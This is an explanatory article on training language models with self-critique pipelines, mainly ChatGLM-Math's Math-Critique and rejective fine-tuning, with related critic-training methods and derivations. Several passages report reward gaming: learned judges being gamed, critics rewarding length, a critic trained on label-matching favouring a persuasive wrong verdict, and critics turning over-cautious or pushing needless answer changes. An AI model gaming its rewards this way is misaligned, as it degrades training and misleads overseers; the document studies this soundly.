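# Self-critique pipelines: training a language model on its own judged answers

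## What is a self-critique pipeline?

A self-critique pipeline is a procedure for training a language model on its own answers. Developers first turn a copy of the model into a critic, which reads a question and an answer and returns a written assessment, a score or both. The original model then answers a large set of questions, the critic scores the answers, and the developers use the scores to choose what the model trains on next. *ChatGLM-Math* (2024) describes the fullest published case, a pipeline built by Xu, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They wanted to make a chat model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training changes) better at mathematics without making it worse at ordinary conversation.

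### How developers make a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, even when a user wants an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a prompt that asks for France's capital. A base model might carry on by asking the same thing about Germany, as if the prompt were part of a quiz.

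Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that by training the model to reproduce good answers to a collection of questions. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but it is usually scored only on the answer. After SFT, it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. SFT cannot teach the model that one acceptable answer is better than another, or that some answers are bad, because it only provides text to imitate.

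That is the job of feedback learning, the stage in which a model learns from judgements of its own outputs. The older standard is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual rule linking the numbers to the choices:

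P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the chat model close to a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which Lambert treats as the canonical version, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

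Recipes have grown a good deal since then, mostly by adding reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as a numerical answer or a software test. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, follows SFT with seven further stages: reasoning, coding, instruction-following, three kinds of tool use, and RLHF. It orders them mainly by how easily a model could game each reward. RLHF comes last because a learned judge of open-ended writing is much easier to game than an exact check, and putting it last gives it the least time to do damage. A self-critique pipeline makes a learned judge central to training, which is riskier, although in the ChatGLM case the judge is given a correct solution when it scores.

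### The vocabulary, on one question

One question from the ChatGLM-Math training data can illustrate most of the terms. Runners race over 400 metres on a track whose innermost bend has a diameter of 72.6 metres, and each lane is 1.25 metres wide. How far apart should the first two lanes start? The second lane adds one lane width to each side of the circle, which makes its diameter 2.5 metres larger, so the starts should be 2.5π metres apart, or about 7.85 metres.

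A *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a question. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to the correct answer, 7.85, and 0.3 to 3.93, which comes from widening the circle on one side only. The remaining 0.1 is spread over all other answers. *Sampling* several answers means drawing from this distribution repeatedly. Ten draws will give about six correct answers, and a critic then has to sort them from the wrong ones.

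*Log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. A model writes token by token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. In the example, the correct answer has a log-likelihood of ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the wrong one has ln 0.3 = −1.20. A value closer to zero means the answer is more likely. SFT raises the log-likelihood of the example answers.

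*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

If training shifts the three probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.09. If the probabilities don't change, it is zero. People loosely call it a distance, but swapping the two policies gives a different value (about 0.10 here). The RLHF penalty is this divergence multiplied by a constant, β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

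Data are *on-policy* when the model being trained wrote them, such as ten answers the current model gives to the race-track question. The exam book's printed solution is *off-policy*, and so is an answer from another company's model or from last month's version of this one. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning proper, on-policy data come from the model exactly as it is at that moment, whereas people who work on preference training also count answers from the checkpoint at which the current stage began. ChatGLM-Math is on-policy in this looser sense.

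### Why mathematics and conversation compete

Human preference is a poor guide to whether a derivation is correct. Xu and colleagues argue that RLHF improves the text people read but often overlooks accuracy and logical coherence, which harms a model's mathematical ability. Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for ability that a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. Xu and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model, its score for Chinese language rose from 7.11 to 7.60 out of 10, while its average on two mathematics tests fell from 58.3 to 57.7. This is weak evidence of an alignment tax, because the drop is only 0.6 points and has no margin of error.

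*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence. Its experiments include a setting that turns the strength of alignment up or down. Turning it up lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 82.2 to 65.5. Llama 3.1 8B lost only about two points under the same treatment, and both models improved on a test of truthfulness. So stronger alignment can lower benchmark scores, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model. Lambert reports the same trade-off from early practice, when Alibaba's first Qwen team found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

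Conversely, fine-tuning a model on worked solutions tends to make it better at mathematics but worse at conversation. Xu and colleagues point to InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter model whose mathematical edition scored 60.2 on the two mathematics tests, against 57.2 for the chat edition, but 6.53 for language, against 7.68. The language loss is far larger than any in the DeepSeek comparison, though the two editions were released separately and may differ in more than their mathematics training. The loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

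Every stage of training adjusts the same parameters, so a later stage can weaken or improve skills that earlier stages trained. Chang and colleagues warn that ordering the stages carefully does not protect earlier gains. Their model scored 67.8 on a test of repairing real software after the stage devoted to coding agents, but 65.6 two stages later. Its score for following instructions over several turns of conversation rose from 55.8 to 65.8 after the stage that targeted that skill had finished.

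### The pipeline, step by step

The remedy in ChatGLM-Math keeps feedback learning and changes the judge. There are seven steps.

1. Train a critic. The inputs are questions, reference answers (known correct solutions), answers that various models have written, and labels grading those answers. The output is Math-Critique, a model that compares a new answer with the reference answer and returns a short analysis and a score.

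2. Sample answers. The inputs are a varied set of questions and the chat model as SFT left it. The output is five to ten attempts at each question.

3. Keep the good ones. The critic takes the attempts, with the reference answers beside them, and scores each one. What survives is a set of correct answers, drawn only from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

4. Fine-tune. The developers mix the surviving answers with the original SFT data, which cover everyday tasks, and train on the mixture. This is rejective fine-tuning (RFT), and its output is a stronger model.

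5. Sample again. The stronger model takes questions that still gave trouble in the earlier round and produces fresh attempts, including its current mistakes.

6. Form pairs. The critic scores the fresh attempts. For each question the best becomes the "chosen" answer and the worst the "rejected" one.

7. Run DPO. The inputs are the pairs and a frozen reference model. Training raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to its rejected partner, measured against the reference model, and the output is the finished chat model.

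The race-track question could pass through all seven. The first round keeps an attempt that reaches 7.85 metres by sound steps as an example to imitate, and discards an attempt that reaches 3.93. If the fine-tuned model still sometimes makes the one-sided error, the second round uses an attempt with that error as the rejected answer in a pair.

The process can also repeat. Xu and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as a possible starting point for a new critic and another round of filtering. People label data once, at the beginning, and the rest runs automatically. Speed is part of the appeal, because hand-labelling takes weeks. In that time the base model may have gone through more pretraining, leaving the developers with careful judgements of answers that the current model would no longer give.

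The pipeline is some way from a closed loop, in which every training signal would come from the model itself. In the first step, some labels come from another model and some from people, so Xu and colleagues' claim that the pipeline removes the need for outside supervising models and manual annotation is too strong for that step. In the later steps, the critic still relies on reference answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that when a model generates its own training data, human curation moves to whatever decides which outputs count as successes. In ChatGLM-Math, that decision rests mostly on the reference answer.

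### Where the idea came from, and what it is not

The pipeline combines two older lines of work. The first has a model write many solutions, discards those that fail a check and fine-tunes on the rest. STaR (2022) did this by checking final answers against known ones, and a 2023 paper by Yuan and colleagues named the method RFT. The second replaces human judges with AI, beginning with Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a model judged answers against written principles. AI judging spread largely because it is cheaper: Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more and one AI judgement at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, add that the bias can grow when one model both writes and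 judges the training data. ChatGLM-Math uses a single critic both to filter answers and to choose pairs. Xu and colleagues say they were the first to have a model generate and critique its training answers without human annotators or outside models. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, published in January of the same year, also describes a model judging its own answers for training, which seems to weaken that claim.

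Asking a chatbot to check its work is different from training it on its own judged answers. Tayal and colleagues distinguish the two by when the feedback takes effect and what it modifies. A user who replies "you widened the circle on one side only" may well get 7.85 metres on the second attempt, and a method called Self-Refine automates this exchange by having the model criticise and revise its own draft. Neither changes the model's weights, so the next person to ask about the race track gets the same policy, with the same three in ten chance of answering 3.93.

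Best-of-N sampling is easy to confuse with a self-critique pipeline because both generate several attempts and score them. Best-of-N sampling returns the top-scoring attempt to the user without training on it. A self-critique pipeline trains the model on the top-scoring attempts, so the critic's judgement, including its mistakes, affects every later conversation. Developers can turn a method that only improves answers at inference time into a self-critique pipeline by saving the improved answers and fine-tuning on them, as Anthropic did with revised answers in the first half of Constitutional AI.

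## How is a language model trained to be its own critic?

Math-Critique, the critic that Xu and colleagues trained, scores each answer from 1 to 10:

MC(question, reference answer, model answer) → (critique, score)

The grading instructions put the correctness of the final answer first and the correctness of each step second. They divide the scale into four grades:

- 1–2: the final answer is wrong, and the solution goes wrong almost from the start.
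- 3–5: the final answer is wrong, but the first half of the working is sound.
- 6–8: the final answer is right, but some steps contain errors.
- 9–10: the final answer and all the steps are right.

A solution to the race-track question should score between 3 and 5 if it handles the inner lane correctly but then widens the circle on only one side and gets 3.93 metres.

A simple program could compare final answers with the reference, but it would mark some correct answers wrong because they are written differently. In one published example, the question asks for the general solution of a system of linear equations. The reference answer uses k for the arbitrary constant, and the model's answer uses p. Math-Critique judged the two equivalent and gave the model's answer a score of 9.

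The critic writes its critique before the score so that the score can draw on it, which makes the critique useful even if nobody reads it. To test how much this helps, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CritiqueLLM*, trained a general-purpose critic, then trained another on the same data with the explanations removed. On AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language tasks, the first critic's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores, compared with 0.509 for the second. When choosing the better of two answers, the first agreed with people 71% of the time and the second 60%.

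### A worked example

One problem in the ChatGLM-Math paper is to find y in the equation 4x − 3y = 12 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Rearranging gives y = 4x/3 − 4, so the correct values are −4, −8/3, −4/3 and 0. Claude-2, an Anthropic model, answered −4, −2, 0 and 2. It substituted each value of x correctly but made mistakes in the division. For example, when x = 1, it reached −3y = 8 and concluded that y = −2.

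Math-Critique gave this answer a score of 3, which fits the grading instructions because the result is wrong but the method and the first value are right. However, its critique corrects only the values for x = 1 and x = 3 and misses the error at x = 2, where the reference answer gives −4/3. Xu and colleagues say that the critic accurately located the error, but it found only two of the three errors.

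The omission would not have affected the pipeline, which trains on the scores and ignores the text of the critiques. It would matter to a developer who wanted the model to use the critique to revise its answer, because one error in three would remain.

The same critique credits Claude-2's answer for its structure and level of detail, neither of which is in the grading instructions. The critic also praised the answer in the linear-equations example for being more detailed than the reference. Both scores look reasonable, but a critic that rewards detail could score a long solution higher than a short one that is just as good.

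### Where the labels came from

To build the training data, Xu and colleagues collected exam questions from junior high school to university level, along with reference answers. They added attempts by several versions of ChatGLM and by other models, then scored these attempts with CritiqueLLM, the critic that Ke and colleagues had built. Where the scores were very high or very low, they used CritiqueLLM's labels directly. In an early version of the paper, Xu and colleagues say they also used an "ORM" for this step, presumably an outcome reward model, which estimates whether a solution reaches the right result.

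Some of the attempts with middling scores went to human annotators, who sorted them into the four grades and rewrote the critiques to match. This makes sense because a correct result with a faulty step in the middle takes more care to judge than a perfect or hopeless solution, which is fairly easy to recognise.

The paper's main text has about 10,000 machine-labelled examples and 5,000 human-labelled ones, but its appendix has 8,800 and 6,500. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which raises the human share from a third to 42%. Both shares seem high for manual work that they call "minimal", especially since the annotators took the harder cases.

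The critic itself starts as a copy of the base model of ChatGLM3-32B, and Xu and colleagues fine-tune it on these examples.

### How accurate is it?

Xu and colleagues tested Math-Critique and two OpenAI models on 800 human-graded answers. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that a judge correctly classified as right or wrong. The other rows show how closely the judge's scores followed the four human grades, with 100 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relationship. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman and Kendall use only their order.

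| Measure | Math-Critique-32B | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Pearson correlation | 80.4 | 80.5 | 31.8 |
| Spearman correlation | 77.1 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Kendall correlation | 70.2 | 71.0 | 30.1 |

Math-Critique and GPT-4 are effectively tied. Their accuracy differs by two or three answers out of 800, which is within the margin of error of about two percentage points either way. GPT-4 is slightly ahead on all three correlations. Math-Critique's result was good for a 32-billion-parameter model in early 2024.

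I would put less weight on it as evidence of skill in mathematics, though.

The critic had a correct solution to compare against, and it had trained on labels from people who followed the same grading rules, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4. Xu and colleagues compared it only with other language models, so the test does not show how much the critic adds to a program that checks the final answer.

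At 90.5% accuracy, about 76 of 800 judgements are wrong. Wrongly accepted answers do more harm during fine-tuning than wrongly rejected ones, because the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers. The published accuracy counts both kinds of error together.

### How far is the critic "self"?

Xu and colleagues correctly say that the critic and the chat model come from a single foundation model. They also claim not to rely on people or outside models, but this is not true of the labels.

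People supplied 6,500 of Math-Critique's labels, and CritiqueLLM supplied the other 8,800. Ke and colleagues, who also worked at Tsinghua and Zhipu AI, built CritiqueLLM on a small ChatGLM model and trained it on critiques written by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers for that training data, and people checked the answers and revised them where necessary. These details come from a later revision of the CritiqueLLM paper, while Xu and colleagues cite the first version, whose training method may have differed. If it was similar, more than half of Math-Critique's labels trace back to GPT-4, which makes the tie with GPT-4 less surprising.

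CritiqueLLM's critiques were also of doubtful value for improving mathematics answers. Ke and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its answers using these critiques, without reference answers. The average score across all tasks rose from 6.39 to 6.53 out of 10, but mathematics fell from 6.16 to 6.00 and logical reasoning from 5.32 to 5.14. In the failed cases, they found misleading critiques of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by using only CritiqueLLM's most extreme scores.

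The reference answer is probably the most important outside help the critic gets. When Ke and colleagues removed it, the correlation between CritiqueLLM's scores and human scores fell from 0.555 to 0.366. GPT-4's fell less, from 0.629 to 0.523. They calculated these correlations among answers to the same question, which a self-critique pipeline must compare correctly. The results come from AlignBench, which covers much more than mathematics, so the drop for Math-Critique could be larger or smaller.

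The pipeline still needs outside supervision, but it is valuable because a single round of labelling can support many judgements. The fine-tuning stage drew on about 117,000 questions. At five to ten attempts each, that would mean roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million judgements from 15,300 labelled examples.

### Learning from human critiques

Researchers were training models to criticise their own answers before ChatGLM-Math. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to help people judge work that they could not easily check alone. They chose a task that people could still check with some effort: summarising one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Human labellers wrote summaries, critiques of the model's summaries, and improved versions. The researchers then trained a single model on all of these tasks, so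 that any information it had about mistakes when writing a summary would also be available when it wrote a critique.

Labellers who saw eight of the critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted to mislead the reader. Labellers found this flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so most of the extra criticisms were valid too.

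Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. On the race-track question, for example, a critic might correctly give 3.93 metres a low score but wrongly attribute the error to the rounding of π. They had the model write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used its written critiques, which a human judged for validity and severity. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect problems that its critiques don't describe.

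This happened with the summaries and with a type of logic puzzle. With addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the written critiques did better. This may be partly because an outside check threw out the bad ones, so a wrong guess did little harm. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap closes as models grow. They also point out that a model might recognize a weak summary by its writing style and so have no specific flaw to report.

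This gap is tolerable for a pipeline like ChatGLM-Math, which uses only the score. It is a more serious problem for human oversight, because a person who sees a low score with an unconvincing explanation has little reason to believe the score.

### Self-written critiques, with a filter

Human critiques are expensive, and a developer whose model is already the strongest can't get critiques from a stronger one. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Critic-RM, a method designed to avoid needing either. It starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score. If the better answer does not get the higher average score, the method drops the pair. The model then either summarises the remaining critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two.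 Finally, it trains on them, first to write critiques and then to predict a reward from an answer and its critique.

A standard reward model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Critic-RM scored 89.6 with summarised critiques and 90.5 with ranked ones. Most of the improvement came from safety questions, where the score rose by more than ten points. On reasoning questions, which include mathematics and code, it rose from 88.0 to 88.9 or 90.6, depending on the version.

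Yu and colleagues say this works without extra supervision. That is accurate compared with a standard reward model, which needs the same labelled pairs. But the method uses those labels, rather than the model's own judgement, to select which critiques the model learns from. The labels come mostly from people or, in mathematics, from known correct answers.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

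Models that critique mathematical solutions often repeat the step they are supposed to check and then approve it. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to check steps more carefully. Its task was harder than Math-Critique's because it had to find the first wrong step in a solution without a reference answer.

Yang and colleagues began with a larger model from the same family, with 72 billion parameters. It critiqued each step of a solution, then either checked the step in a different way or looked for faults in its first critique. They kept a solution only if all the second verdicts matched existing human labels, and merged each pair of critiques into one. This gave them about 4,500 long critiques for the small model to imitate. Among the steps that people had marked as wrong, the larger model had missed about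 one in seven in its first critique and corrected those misses in its second.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final verdict and 0 otherwise. One version used 40,700 human-labelled examples, and another used 14,200 automatically labelled ones. To produce the automatic labels, a model repeatedly finished each solution from each intermediate step. If most attempts succeeded from the earlier steps and every attempt failed from a certain step onwards, that step was probably the first error.

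Yang and colleagues measured performance with an F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a critic that approves everything scores zero. The original small model averaged 34.1 across six test sets. Imitation raised this average to 54.1, about level with the 72-billion-parameter teacher at 54.6. Reinforcement learning raised it to 63.5 with automatic labels and 67.1 with human ones, ahead of GPT-4o at 58.2. A critic can therefore outperform its teacher if the correct verdicts come from another source. Here they came from human labels or from automatic labels that depended on known final answers.

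Yang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a problem about four consecutive even numbers, starting with x, whose sum is a perfect square, y². A step in the solution states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The original model approves the step. The trained critic rejects it, arguing at length that y only has to be even. Yang and colleagues count the rejection as correct, but the step's conclusion is true. The sum is 4x + 12, and writing y = 2k gives x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so 2k − 2 and 2k + 2 are both multiples of 4. The critic did not use the fact that x is even. The solution could have explained the step better, but the critic's objection is wrong. This one case does not cancel the gains on the benchmarks, but it shows how a reward for matching a label can favour a persuasive argument for a bad verdict.

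### Rewarding criticism that helps

A critic can also be trained by rewarding critiques that lead to better answers. One model, the actor, answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor revises. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding the critic according to whether the revised answer is correct works poorly. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the critic became too cautious, leaving correct answers alone but doing little to fix wrong ones.

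They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This had the opposite effect, and the critic pushed the actor to change its answers, including correct ones. If the actor had already found the correct answer of 7.85 metres for the race track, this critic might lead it to change that answer. With both rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

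Xi and colleagues train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns a reward only when its verdict on the original answer is correct. In the second, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is correct, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the first-stage critic. They report that Qwen2.5-7B improved by 9.02% on tasks like those in training and by 5.70% on other tasks.

The initial critiques for this method come from a small Qwen model, not a stronger one, and Xi and colleagues keep those that lead to correct revisions. Every reward depends on an oracle that checks whether an answer is right. The critic doesn't need the oracle after training, which makes it more independent in use than Math-Critique, but it still needs correct answers to learn from.

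### Does learning to criticise improve solving?

Solving problems and criticising solutions are related skills, but a model can be good at one and poor at the other. In the DeepCritic tests, the mathematical edition of Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.0 as a critic, while the general edition scored 34.1. The 72-billion-parameter editions showed the same pattern, scoring 47.9 and 54.6 respectively. A Qwen model of similar size that had learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.4 without any special training as a critic. Skill at working through a problem carefully seems to transfer to criticism, but specialising in mathematics does not guarantee skill as a critic.

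*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) tested whether learning to criticise solutions makes a model better at solving problems. Models trained to criticise flawed solutions beat models trained to imitate correct ones, the usual form of supervised fine-tuning, by 4–10% across six mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the critiques, so the experiment suggests that practising criticism helps, but it does not establish that a model can improve by learning from critiques it wrote itself.

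In ChatGLM-Math, Xu and colleagues train the critic and the chat model as separate copies, so what the critic learns about mathematics can influence the chat model only through the answers the critic selects.

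## How does rejective fine-tuning use the critic's scores?

Rejective fine-tuning uses the critic's scores only to filter answers. Developers train the model to imitate answers that score above a threshold and discard the rest. An answer that barely passed therefore counts as much in training as one with a perfect score.

### The procedure in ChatGLM-Math

Xu and colleagues ran this stage in seven steps.

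1. Convert each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar questions. Group the questions into clusters and draw evenly from each cluster, so that a common type of question, such as percentages, does not dominate.
2. Have the chat model answer each question five to ten times.
3. Score every answer with Math-Critique.
4. Remove duplicate answers.
5. Keep only questions that have both right and wrong answers, and from those keep the answers that score above the threshold.
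6. Add the ordinary SFT data.
7. Fine-tune the base model on the mixture by maximum likelihood, which means raising the log-likelihood of the example answers. Training ran for 8,000 steps with 64 examples in each.

The mathematics data for this stage came to 116,762 items:

| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 28,597 | 24.5% |
| Junior high school | 21,303 | 18.2% |
| Senior high school | 18,917 | 16.2% |
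| College | 4,001 | 3.4% |
| MetaMath | 6,291 | 5.4% |
| Simulated dialogue | 37,653 | 32.2% |

Xu and colleagues added English problems from MetaMath, an existing collection. School pupils, university students and other annotators supplied mathematics problems they had met in daily life for use in the simulated dialogues. Xu and colleagues describe the total as data points that "went through" the screening, which could mean questions that entered the filter or examples that came out of it.

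### What the threshold lets through

Xu and colleagues define the data set with a formula:

D = { (qᵢ, aᵢⱼ) : (1/n) Σₓ MC(aᵢₓ) < 1 and MC(aᵢⱼ) > 0.7 }

Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢⱼ is one of its n answers, and MC is the Math-Critique score. The usual setting is 0.7. Math-Critique scores run from 1 to 10, so the formula must use a rescaled version, presumably the score divided by ten.

In an invented example, the model answers the race-track question five times, and the critic scores the answers 10, 8, 2, 9 and 1.

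| Answer | Score | Rescaled | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | no |
| D | 9 | 0.9 | yes |
| E | 1 | 0.1 | no |

The average is 0.6, which is below 1, so the question stays. Answers A, B and D become training examples.

Answer B is a problem because the grading instructions give a score of 6 to 8 to answers that reach the right result but contain errors in some steps. B might reach 7.85 metres after misstating the radius of the second lane, and the model would learn to reproduce that error along with the rest of the answer. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude B but leave fewer training examples.

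The cutoff between scores of 7 and 8 also falls within a single grade, and the human labels gave the critic little basis for distinguishing them.

The first condition is meant to require that a question have both right and wrong answers, but the printed formula is looser. It excludes a question only if every answer scores 10, so a question with five answers that all scored 9 would pass, although none of them is wrong. Questions with no right answers are still excluded, because none of their answers clears the threshold.

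### Why it resembles reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that its expected reward rises. Suppose the reward r is 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 for any other answer. The expected reward J is then the probability that the model gives a passing answer to question q:

J = Σ π(a|q) r(a)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and π is the policy. Training follows the gradient of J, which is the direction in the parameters along which J rises fastest. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so:

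∇J = Σ π(a|q) r(a) ∇log π(a|q)

This is an average over the answers the model would give, and developers can estimate it by sampling n of them:

∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ r(aⱼ) ∇log π(aⱼ|q)

The result is called a policy gradient. Failed answers have a reward of zero, so they add nothing to the sum. If k answers pass, the policy gradient is the sum of the gradients of their log-likelihoods, divided by n. RFT raises the average log-likelihood of the same k answers, so its gradient is the same sum divided by k. The two gradients point in the same direction, and RFT's is longer by a factor of n/k.

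The race-track policy from earlier gave probability 0.6 to 7.85, 0.3 to 3.93 and 0.1 to everything else. A model computes raw scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. If each answer is treated as a single choice with its own logit, the policy gradient for the three logits is +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The RFT gradient is +0.40, −0.30 and −0.10, which is the same vector divided by 0.6. The model never trains on the wrong answers, but they still lose probability because the probabilities must add up to 1.

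Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) derived the policy gradient for *STaR*, their early version of rejective fine-tuning (RFT). *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point about a close relative of RFT.

The match holds only while the answers come from the current policy. After the first update, the stored answers come from an older policy, π_old. A correct estimate would then multiply each term by the ratio π(a|q)/π_old(a|q). This correction is called importance sampling, and plain RFT omits it.

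The difference grows as training continues. Suppose six stored answers to the race-track question are correct, of which five calculate both circumferences and subtract, and one multiplies 2.5 by π. A policy gradient would vanish once the model was always right, whatever its mix of methods, but maximum likelihood on the stored answers would keep pushing the model towards using the two methods in a five-to-one ratio. The stored answers also contain no information about mistakes the model starts making after they were sampled.

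Rejective fine-tuning in ChatGLM-Math matches a policy gradient only loosely from the first step, because the chat model wrote the answers but training restarts from the base model. This stage is more accurately described as training the base model to imitate the chat model's filtered answers. Zelikman and colleagues also restarted from the original model in each round, and they presented their method only as an approximation to a policy gradient.

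### Why very easy and very hard questions teach little

If the model never solves a question, every reward is zero and the question contributes nothing. If the model always solves it, J is already at its maximum of 1, so the policy gradient is zero on average. RFT on such a question would still change the model, but mainly by making it repeat the solutions it happened to sample.

In the race-track example, the policy gradient for the correct answer's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering correctly. The gradient is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and it falls the same way as p approaches zero.

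Developers do not know p and have to estimate it from a few samples. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of getting five right answers in a row and a 35% chance of getting ten. With five to ten attempts, the ChatGLM-Math filter would therefore drop many questions on which the model still makes mistakes. It would also drop many questions that the model solves 10% of the time, because the model is just as likely to get those wrong on every attempt.

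Li and colleagues treat a question's difficulty as depending on the model and how its answers are sampled. The same question can be too hard for one model, useful for a second and too easy for a third. They recommend that developers who publish a difficulty estimate also give the model, the number of attempts, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), the checker and the date.

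### STaR: keeping reasoning that reaches the right answer

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning and an answer to each training question. If the answer matched the known one, they kept the reasoning. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning they had kept, used the new model to answer the questions again, and repeated this until the results stopped improving.

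The method reached 10.1% accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-J scored 3.1% when prompted with worked examples but not trained, and 5.8% when trained to give answers without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method scored 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for training on answers alone.

The loop stalled when the model could solve no new training questions. On GSM8K, the model trained on only a quarter of the questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalisation. For each question the model had failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint from the training text. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K it added only 0.6 points.

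Checking only the final answer lets bad reasoning into the training data. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right about 20% of the time. When sampled at a higher temperature, the model reached more correct answers by faulty reasoning, and training on them hurt its performance. This is the best reason to use a critic that checks the steps as well as the result, although a threshold of 0.7 loses part of the benefit.

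### The value of different solutions

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions to each question. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a calculation that a program found to be wrong. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations, added these to the original data, and fine-tuned the original pretrained models on the combined data.

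The two race-track methods above would count as distinct because one subtracts two circumferences and the other makes a single multiplication. But the definition is broad enough to also count 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as distinct.

| Model | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RFT | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
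| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33B model wrote more correct solutions than any other model, but training on them did not improve its score. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The model, they say, had largely memorised the human solutions to its training questions, so its correct answers were mostly repeats. When they trained it on solutions pooled from all five models, with an average of 13.65 distinct solutions per question, its score rose to 57.9. LLaMA 7B's score rose to 49.1 on the same pool.

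Two other results also suggest that the variety of solutions matters more than their number. Removing repeated solutions improved accuracy for three of four models and greatly reduced training time. Doubling the samples per question from 50 to 100 only raised the number of distinct solutions from about 3.9 to 5.3 for the smaller models.

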